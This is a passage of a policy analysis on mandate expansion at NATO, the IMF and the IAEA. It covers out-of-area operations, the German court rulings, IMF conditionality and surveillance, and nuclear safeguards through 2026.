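The meaning of "out of area" also broadened after 1993, when its advocates were writing about Europe. Ten years later, Asmus (2003) argued in *Rebuilding the Atlantic Alliance* that operations beyond Europe should be a core NATO mission. He proposed that NATO take a lead role in Iraq and suggested that it might one day help enforce an Israeli-Palestinian peace. He recalled that many had rejected the 1993 article as too radical.

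### Four operations and their legal grounds

In Bosnia, NATO acted under UN authority. In March 1993 the Security Council authorized states to enforce the no-fly zone, and that June it authorized them to protect UN peacekeepers and "safe areas" from the air. NATO jets shot down four Bosnian Serb aircraft in February 1994, the first combat in the alliance's history, little more than two years after its leaders had promised to use their weapons only in self-defense. At first, UN officials had to approve each strike. NATO's commanders disliked this arrangement so much that they refused to repeat it. After the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, NATO led a force of about 60,000 troops in Bosnia, with the consent of the warring parties and a new Council mandate.

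Kosovo, a province of Yugoslavia where Serbian forces were driving out ethnic Albanians, was the exception. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from March 1999 without authorization from the UN Security Council, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. NATO's members never settled on one legal justification. They pointed to earlier resolutions in which the Council had found a threat to the peace in Kosovo, and Britain argued that states may use force in exceptional cases to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. Russia proposed a resolution condemning the bombing, and the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three. Yugoslavia sued NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the cases for lack of jurisdiction, so no international court has ruled on the bombing. In June 1999 the Council authorized the peacekeeping force that NATO then led in Kosovo.

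NATO's leaders adopted their next Strategic Concept in Washington in April 1999, while the alliance was still bombing Yugoslavia. Because of the events in Kosovo, Senator Gordon Smith had wanted them to review a draft but not finalize it, according to Roll Call's transcript of his Senate remarks. The final text named the new practice of operating beyond territorial defence "non-Article 5 crisis response operations". It left out the 1991 sentence confirming that the alliance's scope was unchanged.

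NATO's mission in Afghanistan rested on a UN Security Council mandate and the consent of the new Afghan authorities, not on Article 5. The allies invoked Article 5 for the first and only time on 12 September 2001, in response to the attacks on the United States the day before. Under it they sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies and ships to the eastern Mediterranean. The United States invaded Afghanistan with its own coalition, claiming self-defense. The Security Council authorized the International Security Assistance Force in December 2001 to secure Kabul, and NATO took it over in August 2003. By late 2006 the force covered the whole country. At its peak it had more than 130,000 troops from about fifty countries, including many outside the alliance. NATO ended the combat mission in 2014 and withdrew its remaining trainers in 2021, as the Taliban returned to power.

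By 2010 NATO's members treated operations beyond territorial defense as normal. The Strategic Concept that NATO (2010) adopted in Lisbon listed crisis management and cooperation with outside countries as core tasks alongside collective defense. A few months later NATO bombed Libya, this time under UN Security Council Resolution 1973. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, complained in June 2011 that all 28 members had approved the operation but fewer than half were taking part and fewer than a third were flying strike missions. Germany sent no aircraft, although it had not blocked the decision.

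### Why the alliance outlived its enemy

No member had left NATO, though many scholars had predicted that it would dissolve. *Is There Life After Victory*, published in The National Interest in the mid-1990s, restated the historical pattern that after victory a coalition loses its reason to exist and its members begin to worry about each other.

The political scientist Celeste Wallander, in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), offered an explanation that borrows from the economics of firms. A specific asset, such as a mine, is valuable for one purpose and nearly useless for any other, while a general asset, such as a skilled management team, can move to new work. Wallander sorted NATO's rules and structures in this way. The nuclear strategy and the armies massed along the border between the two Germanys were specific to the Soviet threat. The general assets were the standing council,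 the shared logistics and above all the integrated military command, where officers from many countries had planned and trained together for decades. NATO also had arrangements meant to stop its members from fearing each other, chiefly Germany, which had rearmed in the 1950s without a national general staff.

If this is right, NATO should have dropped what was useful only against Moscow and turned the rest to new tasks, and in the 1990s it did roughly that. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, European members reduced their forces by more than 500,000, and NATO removed 80 percent of its shorter-range nuclear weapons. NATO used its command structure to run the Bosnian operations and extended its joint planning and exercises to former enemies through the Partnership for Peace program. Wallander admits that for the first few years NATO survived on inertia and American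 determination, and that its heavy, static forces were poorly suited to peacekeeping.

Her evidence is limited because she interviewed only fifteen American officials and one analyst, many of whom had worked on the changes they described, and looked closely at only one alliance. Her theory is also better at prediction than at explaining intent. An existing headquarters makes a new task easier to take on, but someone still has to want it done.

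On another reading, "creep" is the wrong word because the members wanted these tasks and consented to each one. Brookings' *NATO's Purpose After the Cold War* (2001) describes NATO as having long since become the main institution of a community of Western democracies, with purposes wider than defence. NATO's council decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Each government also decides whether to send troops on a crisis mission, as Libya showed. Members have also refused tasks. France and Germany kept NATO out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that February they and Belgium even delayed plans to protect Turkey in case Iraq struck back.

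Consent within NATO is weaker than it sounds, because the Secretary General's office often circulates a proposal that takes effect unless a government objects by a deadline. An official told Wallander that governments dislike "breaking silence" in this way, so such proposals tend to pass. In the dispute over Turkey, France, Germany and Belgium did object. The other members then moved the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, and approved the plans within days.

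The dissertation *When NATO adapts* finds that member states alone can't fully explain how the alliance changes in a crisis. Still, the record suggests that member governments were the main cause of these changes, not NATO's staff. NATO's general assets made it the obvious choice once governments had decided to act in Bosnia or needed a lasting command for the force in Kabul, but those assets did not commit governments to operations they had decided against. Government consent is a weak check, though, because none of the operations came with a treaty amendment that a parliament could have voted down, and the lack of one led to a court case.

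### The German rulings

Article 59(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the government to get the approval of the Bundestag, the national parliament, for treaties that regulate the country's political relations. The Bundestag approved the NATO treaty in 1955. If a new mission in effect rewrites that treaty, the government should have to seek its approval again.

The question first reached Germany's Federal Constitutional Court over deployments to the Balkans and Somalia. In 1992 and 1993 the government let German crews fly on the radar aircraft that monitored the no-fly zone over Bosnia, sent ships to the Adriatic, and sent soldiers to support the UN in Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats sued, as did the Free Democrats, a governing party. In July 1994 the Court held that Germany may take part in such missions, but that the Bundestag must approve each deployment of armed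 forces, normally in advance. The judges split four to four on whether the government had changed the treaty without the Bundestag's consent, and under the Court's rules a tie meant that it could not find a violation.

The 1999 Strategic Concept raised the question again. The Party of Democratic Socialism, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, brought a case over it, which the Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected on 22 November 2001. The judges first considered whether the leaders in Washington had meant to conclude a treaty, and found evidence on both sides. The leaders had negotiated hard and called the document fundamental, but it had no ratification clause, and most of it was analysis and statements of intent, too general to create obligations.

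The judges then asked whether the content of the 1999 document amended the treaty, whatever the leaders had intended. International law allows states to amend a treaty by conduct, but the Court required a sufficiently clear inconsistency with the existing text. It conceded that crisis response operations were "an important expansion of NATO's tasks" that the treaty had not implied, and that the 1999 document no longer contained the earlier assurance about unchanged scope. The judges nevertheless called the result a "further development" of an open text, because collective defence was intact, members had no duty to join a crisis mission, and the treaty as a whole aimed at preserving peace in the region. Much of this reasoning rests on the preamble and the general purposes in the early articles. Joseph Gold had objected to the same kind of argument at the IMF, where officials read a statement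 of purpose as a source of powers.

Under the judgment, a government exceeds its authority if it helps to change the "essential structural decisions" of the treaty, and Germany may not belong to an alliance that stops serving peace or prepares wars of aggression. Within those limits, the Court left control to the political process. The judges acknowledged the danger that informal steps would gradually change what the treaty means, but answered that the Bundestag could question ministers, withhold money, pass a resolution against the concept or refuse to send troops.

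In *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, the German legal scholar Heiko Sauer (2002) argues that the Court wasted an opportunity to strengthen parliament's role in foreign policy, and instead kept to its earlier line and avoided political trouble. The Court's test is weak because it counts only a clear contradiction of a treaty as an amendment. The vaguer a treaty is, the further governments can take it without asking parliament, and a change made in small steps may never contradict the text at any single step.

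Events that month had also shown how much a government can pressure parliament in a troop vote, the strongest check the Court listed. Six days before the judgment, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had combined the vote on sending soldiers to the campaign in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence in his government. He won with two votes more than he needed. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, a commentary on the two decisions, argues that the maneuver denied the Bundestag and the public a serious debate on the deployment, though parliament would probably have approved it anyway.

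The geographical question arose in 2007, when the Left Party's parliamentary group challenged the Afghan mission after Germany sent reconnaissance jets. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) again found the complaint unfounded. It reasoned that a force in Afghanistan could serve the security of the North Atlantic region because terrorists based there had attacked that region and might do so again. On this view, the treaty still requires operations to serve the region's security but no longer limits where they take place. A government could make a similar argument about almost any place.

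The 1994 requirement for Bundestag approval has had more effect than the limits from 2001. Approvals set a maximum number of troops and usually expire after a year, so ministers must return to defend each mission. The Bundestag has approved nearly every request, but German governments shape their requests with that vote in mind.

### Back to defending territory

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO refocused on defending its members' territory. At a summit in Wales that September, the members agreed to move toward spending 2 percent of their national income on defense within a decade, and to set up a force that could deploy within days. In 2017 NATO stationed multinational battalions in Poland and the three Baltic states. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it did the same in four more countries on its eastern side, and Finland and Sweden gave up decades of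 military non-alignment to join. By then NATO's large expeditions were over, and its peacekeeping force in Kosovo had shrunk from about 50,000 troops to a few thousand.

Measured by troops and money, NATO's widening beyond territorial defence has largely reversed, but its mandate has not narrowed. In the Strategic Concept adopted in Madrid in June 2022, the members named Russia as the most significant and direct threat and put deterrence and defence first, but they kept crisis management and cooperation with outside countries as core tasks. They also addressed climate change and, for the first time in a Strategic Concept, China. They did not give up the power to act outside NATO territory, which they had claimed since the 1990s.

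Article 5 itself has meanwhile expanded to cover more kinds of attack. In 2014 the members agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke it, and in 2021 they said the same about attacks in space. They have turned down other extensions. Lugar proposed in 2006 that a deliberate cut-off of energy supplies should also qualify, since losing gas in midwinter could kill as many people as an invasion. In a later speech, transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Congressional Perspective on the Future of NATO* (2009), he noted that NATO had made energy security part of its planning but had not decided how to respond when a supplier used energy as a weapon. There is thus the same sort of pressure to read the treaty's words "armed attack" broadly as there is with "threat to the peace" in the UN Charter, although the case for a broader reading is stronger here because a cyberattack on a power grid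 can do the damage that the drafters had in mind.

The spending pledge of June 2025 extends the meaning of defence in a similar way. At their summit in The Hague, the members promised to raise spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for armed forces and other core military needs. Up to 1.5 percent may go to protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the arms industry. Members may also count direct aid to Ukraine, which is outside the alliance. They based the pledge on Article 3, which commits them to maintain their capacity to resist attack, so the treaty supports it more directly than it supported the Afghan mission. But the pledge also gives finance ministers a reason to relabel roads, bridges and industrial subsidies as security spending. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, immediately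 said that his country could meet its military commitments with 2.1 percent.

In late 2026 the target date is nine years away, and the members are due to review the plan in 2029. The more immediate change is that NATO now reaches further into its members' own affairs. During the Afghan war it asked governments for soldiers, which they could refuse to send. Now that it has returned to defending its own territory, its plans affect national budgets, ports, railways and telecommunications. Members find it harder to refuse these demands because they all agree that territorial defence is the purpose they signed up for.

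## The IMF and structural conditions

For decades, the IMF has made demands on borrowing governments about their budgets, banks and state companies. The Fund is not a security institution, and its main sanction is to withhold money, but it belongs in this comparison because researchers have measured the widening of its mandate better than that of the other bodies. They can count the Fund's demands in loan documents, whereas nobody can add up how far each Security Council resolution stretched the phrase "threat to the peace". The Fund also has an open-ended criterion of its own, and one member has far more influence than the rest.

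### Budget targets and structural conditions

The Fund's staff negotiate a loan program with the borrower's finance ministry and central bank, and the government sets out its promises in a Letter of Intent. The Executive Board, about two dozen directors who represent all the member states, then approves the loan, which the Fund pays out in installments. Conditionality means that these installments depend on the promises. The most formal promises are called performance criteria, and if a government misses one, the payments stop unless the Board grants a waiver.

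The older kind of condition is a numerical target, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit or on central bank lending. The reasoning behind it dates from the 1950s. When a government covers its deficit by having the central bank create money, people spend more, partly on imports, and the country's foreign currency reserves fall until it has to devalue. The Fund's staff therefore estimated how much money the economy needed, set a target for reserves, and used both to calculate how much the government could borrow. Such a ceiling leaves the choice of taxes and spending cuts to the government, at least formally, and it lapses when the loan ends.

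Structural conditions, which reach into laws and institutions, are harder to undo. As Babb and Buira point out, a government could in theory return to its old budget policy once a loan expired, but it can't easily take back a company it has sold. Structural conditions are also harder to check. Staff can see whether a country has met its quarterly deficit target, but not how far it has gone toward privatizing its telephone company. The conditions on Peru's loans expanded over time. Its first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and set no explicit performance criteria. The 1963 agreement had fiscal and monetary targets, and by 1993 the agreement was thirteen pages long and also covered privatization, trade and labor law.

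Indonesia's program of 1997–98 contained both kinds of condition. The rupiah collapsed in the second half of 1997, and on 5 November the Board approved a loan of about $10 billion. The first budget target was a surplus of 1 percent of national income. As the economy shrank, the Fund relaxed this to a deficit of about 1 percent in January 1998 and about 8.5 percent that June.

The structural conditions went much further into the country's affairs. The government closed sixteen insolvent banks in the first days of the program. On 15 January 1998 President Suharto signed a longer agreement while Michel Camdessus, the Fund's managing director, stood over him with folded arms, a scene that many Indonesians found humiliating. Suharto promised to dissolve his youngest son's clove-trading monopoly and end the tax privileges of the son's car project. He also agreed to stop state funding for a planned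 passenger jet, break up the plywood cartel and limit the state food agency's import monopoly to rice.

Supporters of these demands argued that investors were fleeing a government that ran parts of the economy for the president's family, and that no deficit target would bring them back. Martin Feldstein, an American economist who had advised President Ronald Reagan, disagreed in *Refocusing the IMF* (1998). He thought the Fund should ask whether a reform was necessary to restore the country's access to foreign capital, whether it interfered in matters that belong to a sovereign government, and whether the Fund would demand the same of a large European country. The clove monopoly was indefensible, but it is hard to see how ending it would have steadied the currency, and the rupiah fell further in the week after the signing. Suharto resigned in May, after riots that followed a fuel price increase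 in line with the program.

### Rules meant to limit conditions

The Fund had had rules against this sort of program for almost twenty years. In March 1979 the Executive Board adopted its first Guidelines on Conditionality, which told staff to consider a borrower's social and political objectives. They said performance criteria should normally cover only macroeconomic variables, such as the deficit, credit and reserves, or whatever the Articles required. Staff could add other criteria only in exceptional cases, when their macroeconomic impact made them essential for the program to work.

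That exception eventually became normal practice. Almost any large reform has some macroeconomic impact, and the guidelines did not say how much was enough. The limit also applied only to performance criteria, so staff could instead make a reform a "prior action", which a government must complete before it gets any money. In the 1980s they also began to use "structural benchmarks", smaller steps such as sending a privatization bill to parliament. Missing a benchmark did not automatically stop the payments. A 1997 loan to Ukraine came with 45 prior actions.

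During the 1980s the Fund also created multi-year loans for poor countries, with structural reform as an explicit aim. Its ordinary loans, which had typically lasted a year, soon included structural conditions too.

After the Asian crisis, the Fund tried to limit its use of structural conditions. Horst Köhler, who became managing director in 2000, told staff to streamline them, and in September 2002 the Board adopted new guidelines that required each condition to be critical to a program's goals or to monitoring them. Babb and Buira, writing less than two years later, expected the changes to have little effect. The 1979 guidelines had set tighter limits and failed, and a 2003 loan to Turkey already carried 38 prior actions and 42 structural benchmarks.

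In March 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Board abolished structural performance criteria in all its loans, effective that May. A government that was late with a privatization no longer needed a formal waiver. But structural benchmarks remained, and the Fund considers them in the periodic reviews that determine whether a country gets its next installment. This made the conditions more flexible and less predictable. In 2001 the Fund's own policy department had admitted that it was unclear how staff would decide when a country had missed too many benchmarks.

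### What the counts measure

The IMF stopped using formal structural performance criteria in 2009, so counting only those criteria suggests that the widening of its mandate has completely reversed. Broader counts of structural conditions do not show a complete reversal.

The Fund created its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 to assess its work. The office reports to the Executive Board, not to the managing director. In 2007 it published a study of structural conditions, including prior actions and benchmarks as well as performance criteria, in 216 programs approved between 1995 and 2004. It found that the streamlining had hardly reduced the number of conditions but had shifted them toward taxes, public spending and banks, which are close to the Fund's core work, and away from privatization and trade. Governments met only about half of the conditions on time, and many conditions required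 no more than a plan or a draft law.

In *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) recorded every condition in thirty years of IMF loan agreements, including budget targets. They concluded that the number of conditions was rising again after 2008, and that the Fund was still demanding reforms it claimed to have given up. Their total measures how much the Fund asks of borrowers overall, so only the breakdown by subject is evidence of whether its mandate has widened.

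| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF staff data, reported by Babb and Buira | Formal structural performance criteria, average per program | 2 in 1987, 16 in 1997, 12 in 1999 |
| IMF staff data, reported by Babb and Buira | Prior actions, average per program | Under 0.5 in 1987–90, more than 5 in 1997–2000 |
| Independent Evaluation Office, 2007 | All structural conditions, average per year of a program | About 17 in 1995–2004 |
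| Kentikelenis and colleagues | All conditions, including budget targets, in 131 countries | 55,465 in 1985–2014 |

All the counts show that structural conditions multiplied between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. They differ on the years since, mostly because the Fund changed the form of its conditions and each count covers different forms. They also give every condition equal weight, so selling the national airline counts the same as publishing the central bank's accounts. The total can therefore fall while the Fund's influence over a country's policies grows, or rise because staff have split one reform into many small steps.

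### The macrocritical test

The Fund also reviews the economies of its members, including those that have never borrowed from it, normally once a year, a process it calls surveillance. Governments can ignore the resulting advice, so fewer of them have a strong reason to resist when the Fund widens the scope of surveillance, which makes widening it easier.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) examines how surveillance expanded between 2012 and 2023. The Fund's legal mandate has not changed since 1978, when members amended the Articles after the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed, but the Executive Board has expanded surveillance through its own decisions. In 2007 it put financial regulation on the same footing as exchange rates, monetary policy and budgets. In 2012 it adopted the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which says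 that surveillance will always cover those four subjects and will also cover any other policy that can "significantly influence present or prospective balance of payments or domestic stability". The Fund calls such policies macrocritical.

Between 2018 and 2022 the Board approved separate strategies for five newer subjects: governance (including corruption), social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. In other decisions it named many more, including health, inequality, labor markets, demographic change and geopolitical developments. By 2024 the Fund was also working on artificial intelligence and industrial policy.

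The evaluators concluded that all this was consistent with the Fund's legal framework. This finding is weaker than it sounds because their definition of the mandate includes the Board's decisions as well as the Articles. The Articles also give the Board the first say on how to interpret them, and no outside court reviews its interpretations. A topic the Board has approved is therefore very likely to count as lawful.

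The evaluators' other, stronger finding in the Fund's favor was a broad consensus among members that both the old subjects and the new ones were relevant to their needs. This finding drew on interviews and surveys of officials, directors and staff. Members disagreed about which new subjects mattered most and how deeply the Fund should go into them, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that Fund officials forced climate change or gender on governments that objected to covering them at all.

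The evaluation is much more critical of how the Fund chose its subjects. Staff are supposed to put a new subject through four filters, which the evaluators called "a relatively low hurdle". Whether the subject is macrocritical decides whether the Fund takes it up, and the Fund's own expertise decides whether it gives advice. The subject's relevance, severity and urgency decide how deep the analysis goes. The last filter governs how often the Fund returns to the subject, but nobody has defined it. Board members and staff told the evaluators that these concepts were too vague to apply well, and the guidance for the five strategies sometimes conflicted.

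A subject can easily pass the macrocritical test, since an epidemic, an aging population or a corrupt customs service can each upset a country's finances. The only word in the test that suggests a threshold is "significantly", which the decision does not quantify. It is also hard for a subject to fail the test once it has been admitted. By 2024 the Fund had not judged any of the newer subjects to be no longer macrocritical. The vagueness does let staff fit their advice to each country, and the evaluators expected debate over the right degree of clarity to continue.

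The Fund's decision process also favored expansion. The managing director regularly presents the membership with a statement of priorities called the Global Policy Agenda. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that presenting it so often created an incentive to introduce new subjects just to avoid repetition. The managing director initiated all five strategies in this way. The Board discussed them at eight formal and twenty informal meetings, but many directors said it was hard to change course once the process had started. Staff also consulted some directors privately, so only a select group knew about some changes.

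This growth continued even though the Fund's spending stayed nearly flat in real terms. The tight budget limited the depth of the work much more than the number of subjects, so the Fund covered the new ones thinly. Members agreed to a budget increase in 2021, but it was smaller than management had asked for, and they treated it as a one-off. Staff worked under heavy pressure, and the Fund had to scale back some strategies after publishing them. The Board could not see what each subject cost because the Fund's time-recording system did not track staff work by policy area.

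The evaluators recommended an overall strategy for the newer subjects, better budget data, clearer guidance for staff and common principles for working with other organizations. They suggested that the Fund could cover some of these subjects lightly, for example by noting that an issue matters and leaving the detailed advice to a more expert body, but they did not call for it to drop any. The Board broadly agreed in June 2024, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), although a few directors preferred to leave the strategy to an already planned review of surveillance.

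The IMF Independent Evaluation Office did not cover loan conditions in its evaluation. It considered lending more narrowly focused than surveillance, because a program has to restore stability within a short time. The history of structural conditions suggests that lending has not always stayed this focused.

### Staff-led creep and "mission push"

Babb and Buira distinguish two possible sources of the IMF's wider mandate in both lending and surveillance. One is "mission push" from a powerful member. The other is mission creep, in which staff want their organization to survive and adapt its routines to new problems. Sociologists have long observed organizations outgrowing their original goals in this way.

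They find creep mainly in the early decades. The United States had barred the Fund from lending to countries that received Marshall Plan aid and was blocking other loans until the Fund set strict conditions. Lending fell to zero in 1950. Standard fiscal and monetary conditions gave the Fund the role it needed. Its most powerful member supported them, and its staff could easily measure them. A second expansion followed in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Fund and private banks came to depend on each other to manage the debts of developing countries. The share of letters from six Latin American and Caribbean countries that required governments to avoid falling behind on foreign payments rose from less than 20 percent in 1972–81 to nearly 80 percent in 1982–96.

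Evidence that the US Treasury pushed for structural conditions dates from 1985, when Treasury Secretary James Baker called on the Fund and the World Bank to help liberalize markets in developing countries. The Fund supported his initiative. By the early 2000s academic economists were turning against some of these policies, but the Fund kept prescribing them. The Fund had also taken on money laundering and terrorist financing. Its staff had little expertise in these subjects, but Washington had a strong interest in them after September 2001.

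This evidence is circumstantial, as the paper acknowledges, because it was gathered without access to the Fund's internal discussions. The paper also mentions other plausible causes. The Fund's resources had fallen from 14 percent of world imports in 1970 to less than 3 percent, which gave it a reason to ration loans through stricter conditions, and many economists had come to believe that growth required low inflation and free markets. The paper's account also complicates the distinction, since staff repeatedly proposed structural conditions to the Board in the 1980s, where directors from developing countries at first resisted fiercely. Staff and the Treasury were probably pushing in the same direction, and the paper can't show how far either would have got alone.

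The IMF's record suggests that a wider mandate gives powerful members more influence. A government that has agreed to dozens of reforms will almost certainly miss some. The Fund's management and staff then judge which failures matter, and a borrower with powerful allies has a better chance of leniency. The evidence review *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* finds that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. The United States has long had a privileged role in these judgments because the Fund customarily consulted the US executive director before a loan reached the Board. A loan needs only a simple majority of the votes, so US power over lending has always been largely informal.

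The United States' formal power lies in its veto over amendments to the Articles. An amendment needs the support of three fifths of the members holding 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16 percent. The rule has also stopped a change that Washington favored. In the late 1990s the Treasury wanted an amendment that would let the Fund require members to remove controls on capital, but support collapsed after the Asian crisis and the Board dropped it. Loan conditions had already covered such controls, but the Fund could not get open consent from the whole membership. In 2012 the Fund adopted a policy that accepts some capital controls.

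According to the 2024 evaluation, most Executive Directors thought the managing director had largely driven the choices behind the more recent widening because the Board could not agree, but also thought that some key members' preferences counted for more because of their voting power. This widening was closer to staff-led creep than the structural conditions were, although no managing director could have kept it up against the Fund's largest shareholder.

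### "Back to basics", 2025–26

In April 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in Washington that "mission creep has knocked these institutions off course", referring to the IMF and the World Bank. Center for Global Development analysts noted that his support was conditional on the two institutions staying true to their missions. He wanted the Fund to concentrate on monetary cooperation and financial stability, and to move away from climate, gender and social issues. In his formal statement that month, Bessent (2025) also called for a renewed emphasis on traditional loans that solve a country's balance-of-payments problem in the short term. The Vibes' *IMF laser focused on stability but will support countries on climate risks* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director, welcomed the American support and promised to focus on stability, but said that the Fund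 would still help countries with climate risks.

The Fund acted within months. In September 2025 it was planning to merge its climate division and gender unit into a new division for "macro-financial and structural policies", according to unnamed sources cited in do Rosario's *IMF to revamp key unit as U.S. objects to climate, gender stance*. Bessent welcomed the merger in October. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and World Bank, objected in *Annual Meetings 2025 wrap up* (2025) that the Board had mandated both units' work and that the Fund had declared their subjects macrocritical. Around the same time Dan Katz, Bessent's former chief of staff, became the Fund's second most senior official.

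The merger was the clearest retreat from the wider mandate since the Fund scaled back its structural conditions around 2000, and the Fund carried it out without finding that climate or gender was no longer macrocritical. In June 2026 the evaluation office published a review of the Fund's climate work that called for integrating climate more strongly into surveillance and lending. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026), a few directors questioned whether climate had crowded out the core mandate, but most wanted sustained support for the work. The Fund's largest shareholder now disagreed with a majority of the Board, and the reorganization had followed the shareholder's position.

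Washington kept up the pressure in 2026. In its statement for that year's spring meetings, the U.S. Treasury said that the Fund "has suffered from mission creep" and must drop "extraneous items". Bessent nevertheless told an audience that April that "we are very aligned now", according to GZERO Media (2026), which also reports that member countries felt pressure to avoid the subject of climate. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October he said the Fund was "making progress at getting back to basics" but had to go further. He cited the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which provides long-term lending for problems such as climate change, as an example of lower-value work that the Fund should reduce.

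Critics of mission creep can accept a broad reading of the mandate when it serves a purpose they support. Bessent wants to narrow the Fund's work, but he also wants it to analyze how other governments' "non-market policies" cause global trade imbalances, and he warned that it might otherwise be "sidelined". That request has better support in the Articles than gender policy does, because trade imbalances and exchange rates are central to the Fund's original purpose. But in 2024 the evaluators listed industrial subsidies, one of Washington's main complaints against China, among the new subjects that extended the Fund's work.

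*Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (McIntire 2026) records that the IMF's Board concluded a review of program design and conditionality on 14 September 2026 and one of surveillance three days later. The conditionality review favors fewer but deeper reforms in each program, which the Fund will phase in. McIntire, a blogger critical of the Fund, thinks the review raises questions about its effectiveness without answering them. The review does address the evaluation office's 2007 complaint that many conditions amounted to a plan or a draft law. It will also make counts of conditions harder to interpret, because one deep reform, such as rebuilding a country's tax administration, can constrain a government more than ten draft laws.

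## The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The IMF's Board could decide on its own to take up new subjects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had less freedom when it wanted to search for hidden nuclear sites. Its rights inside a country come from an agreement with that country's government, so it had to ask each government to sign a further one. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a two-thirds majority of the members voting was enough to give the staff the power to name the users of chemical weapons in June 2018, over the objections of Russia, China and India. Writers who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the powers its inspectors have now, which the IAEA took forty years to get.

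### A statute with two purposes

Seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute on 26 October 1956. All 82 states at the conference that settled the text had supported it. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) called this support remarkable for a subject so close to national security, and noted that the new agency was unusual in combining two functions. Under Article II, it is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose (*Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, UK government, 1958).

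The Agency's promotional purpose was broad from the start, so its later work on cancer treatment or crop breeding is not mandate creep. Its policing role was narrow. Safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, come fifth in Article III's list of functions. They covered only what the Agency had supplied and anything that states asked it to inspect. An agency that promotes nuclear power has a motive to be lenient with the countries that build it, but the offer of help also gave poorer countries a reason to let inspectors in.

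The first safeguards rules, adopted in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, which meant research reactors and small power plants. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency's work, extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964, to plants that separate plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. Even then, inspectors saw only the plants that a supplier or the owner had placed under safeguards, so a country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors.

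The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. This was the largest expansion of the IAEA's mandate in its history, and every state bound by it had consented by signing a separate treaty.

The IAEA published the model for the resulting agreements in 1972. A government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts against the material using measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, in time for other governments to respond. The Agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Industrial countries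 worried about commercial secrets, so the model confined routine inspections to agreed points inside declared facilities. The system therefore depended on the declaration. A government risked discovery if it diverted material from a declared plant, but the risk was much lower if it built an undeclared one.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything wrong. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programs and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. In 1991 they found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. The safeguards had missed this weapons program even though they worked as designed.

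The Agency already had the power to make "special inspections" beyond the routine ones under the 1972 model, which might have helped. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency could use them at undeclared sites. A year later the Agency asked to see two such sites in North Korea, which refused and announced within weeks that it would leave the NPT.

The Secretariat then drew up a longer list of reforms and sorted them by legal authority. From 1995 it introduced some under its existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors were already entitled to visit. It concluded that others went beyond those agreements, and the Board put them into a new text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The officials thus asked for the powers they lacked, whereas Joseph Gold had complained that officials at the IMF were treating a purpose as if it were a power.

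A state that accepts the Protocol must report on its uranium mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of specialized equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the Protocol's aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

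The Board could approve this model but could not impose it, because a safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and one state, and neither the Statute nor the NPT lets the Board rewrite it. Only the Security Council could have bound all states at once, as it did when Resolution 1540 required them to adopt weapons laws, and it has not done so for the Protocol. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) therefore lists when the Board approved each state's protocol, when the government signed it, and when it came into force. For Austria these dates are June 1998, September 1998 and April 2004. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

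By then 137 states without nuclear weapons, 73 percent of the total, had brought into force both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes, and India, have narrower protocols. The number of states with both agreements has nearly stopped growing. It was 136 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the only addition in 2024 was Timor-Leste, which has no nuclear industry.

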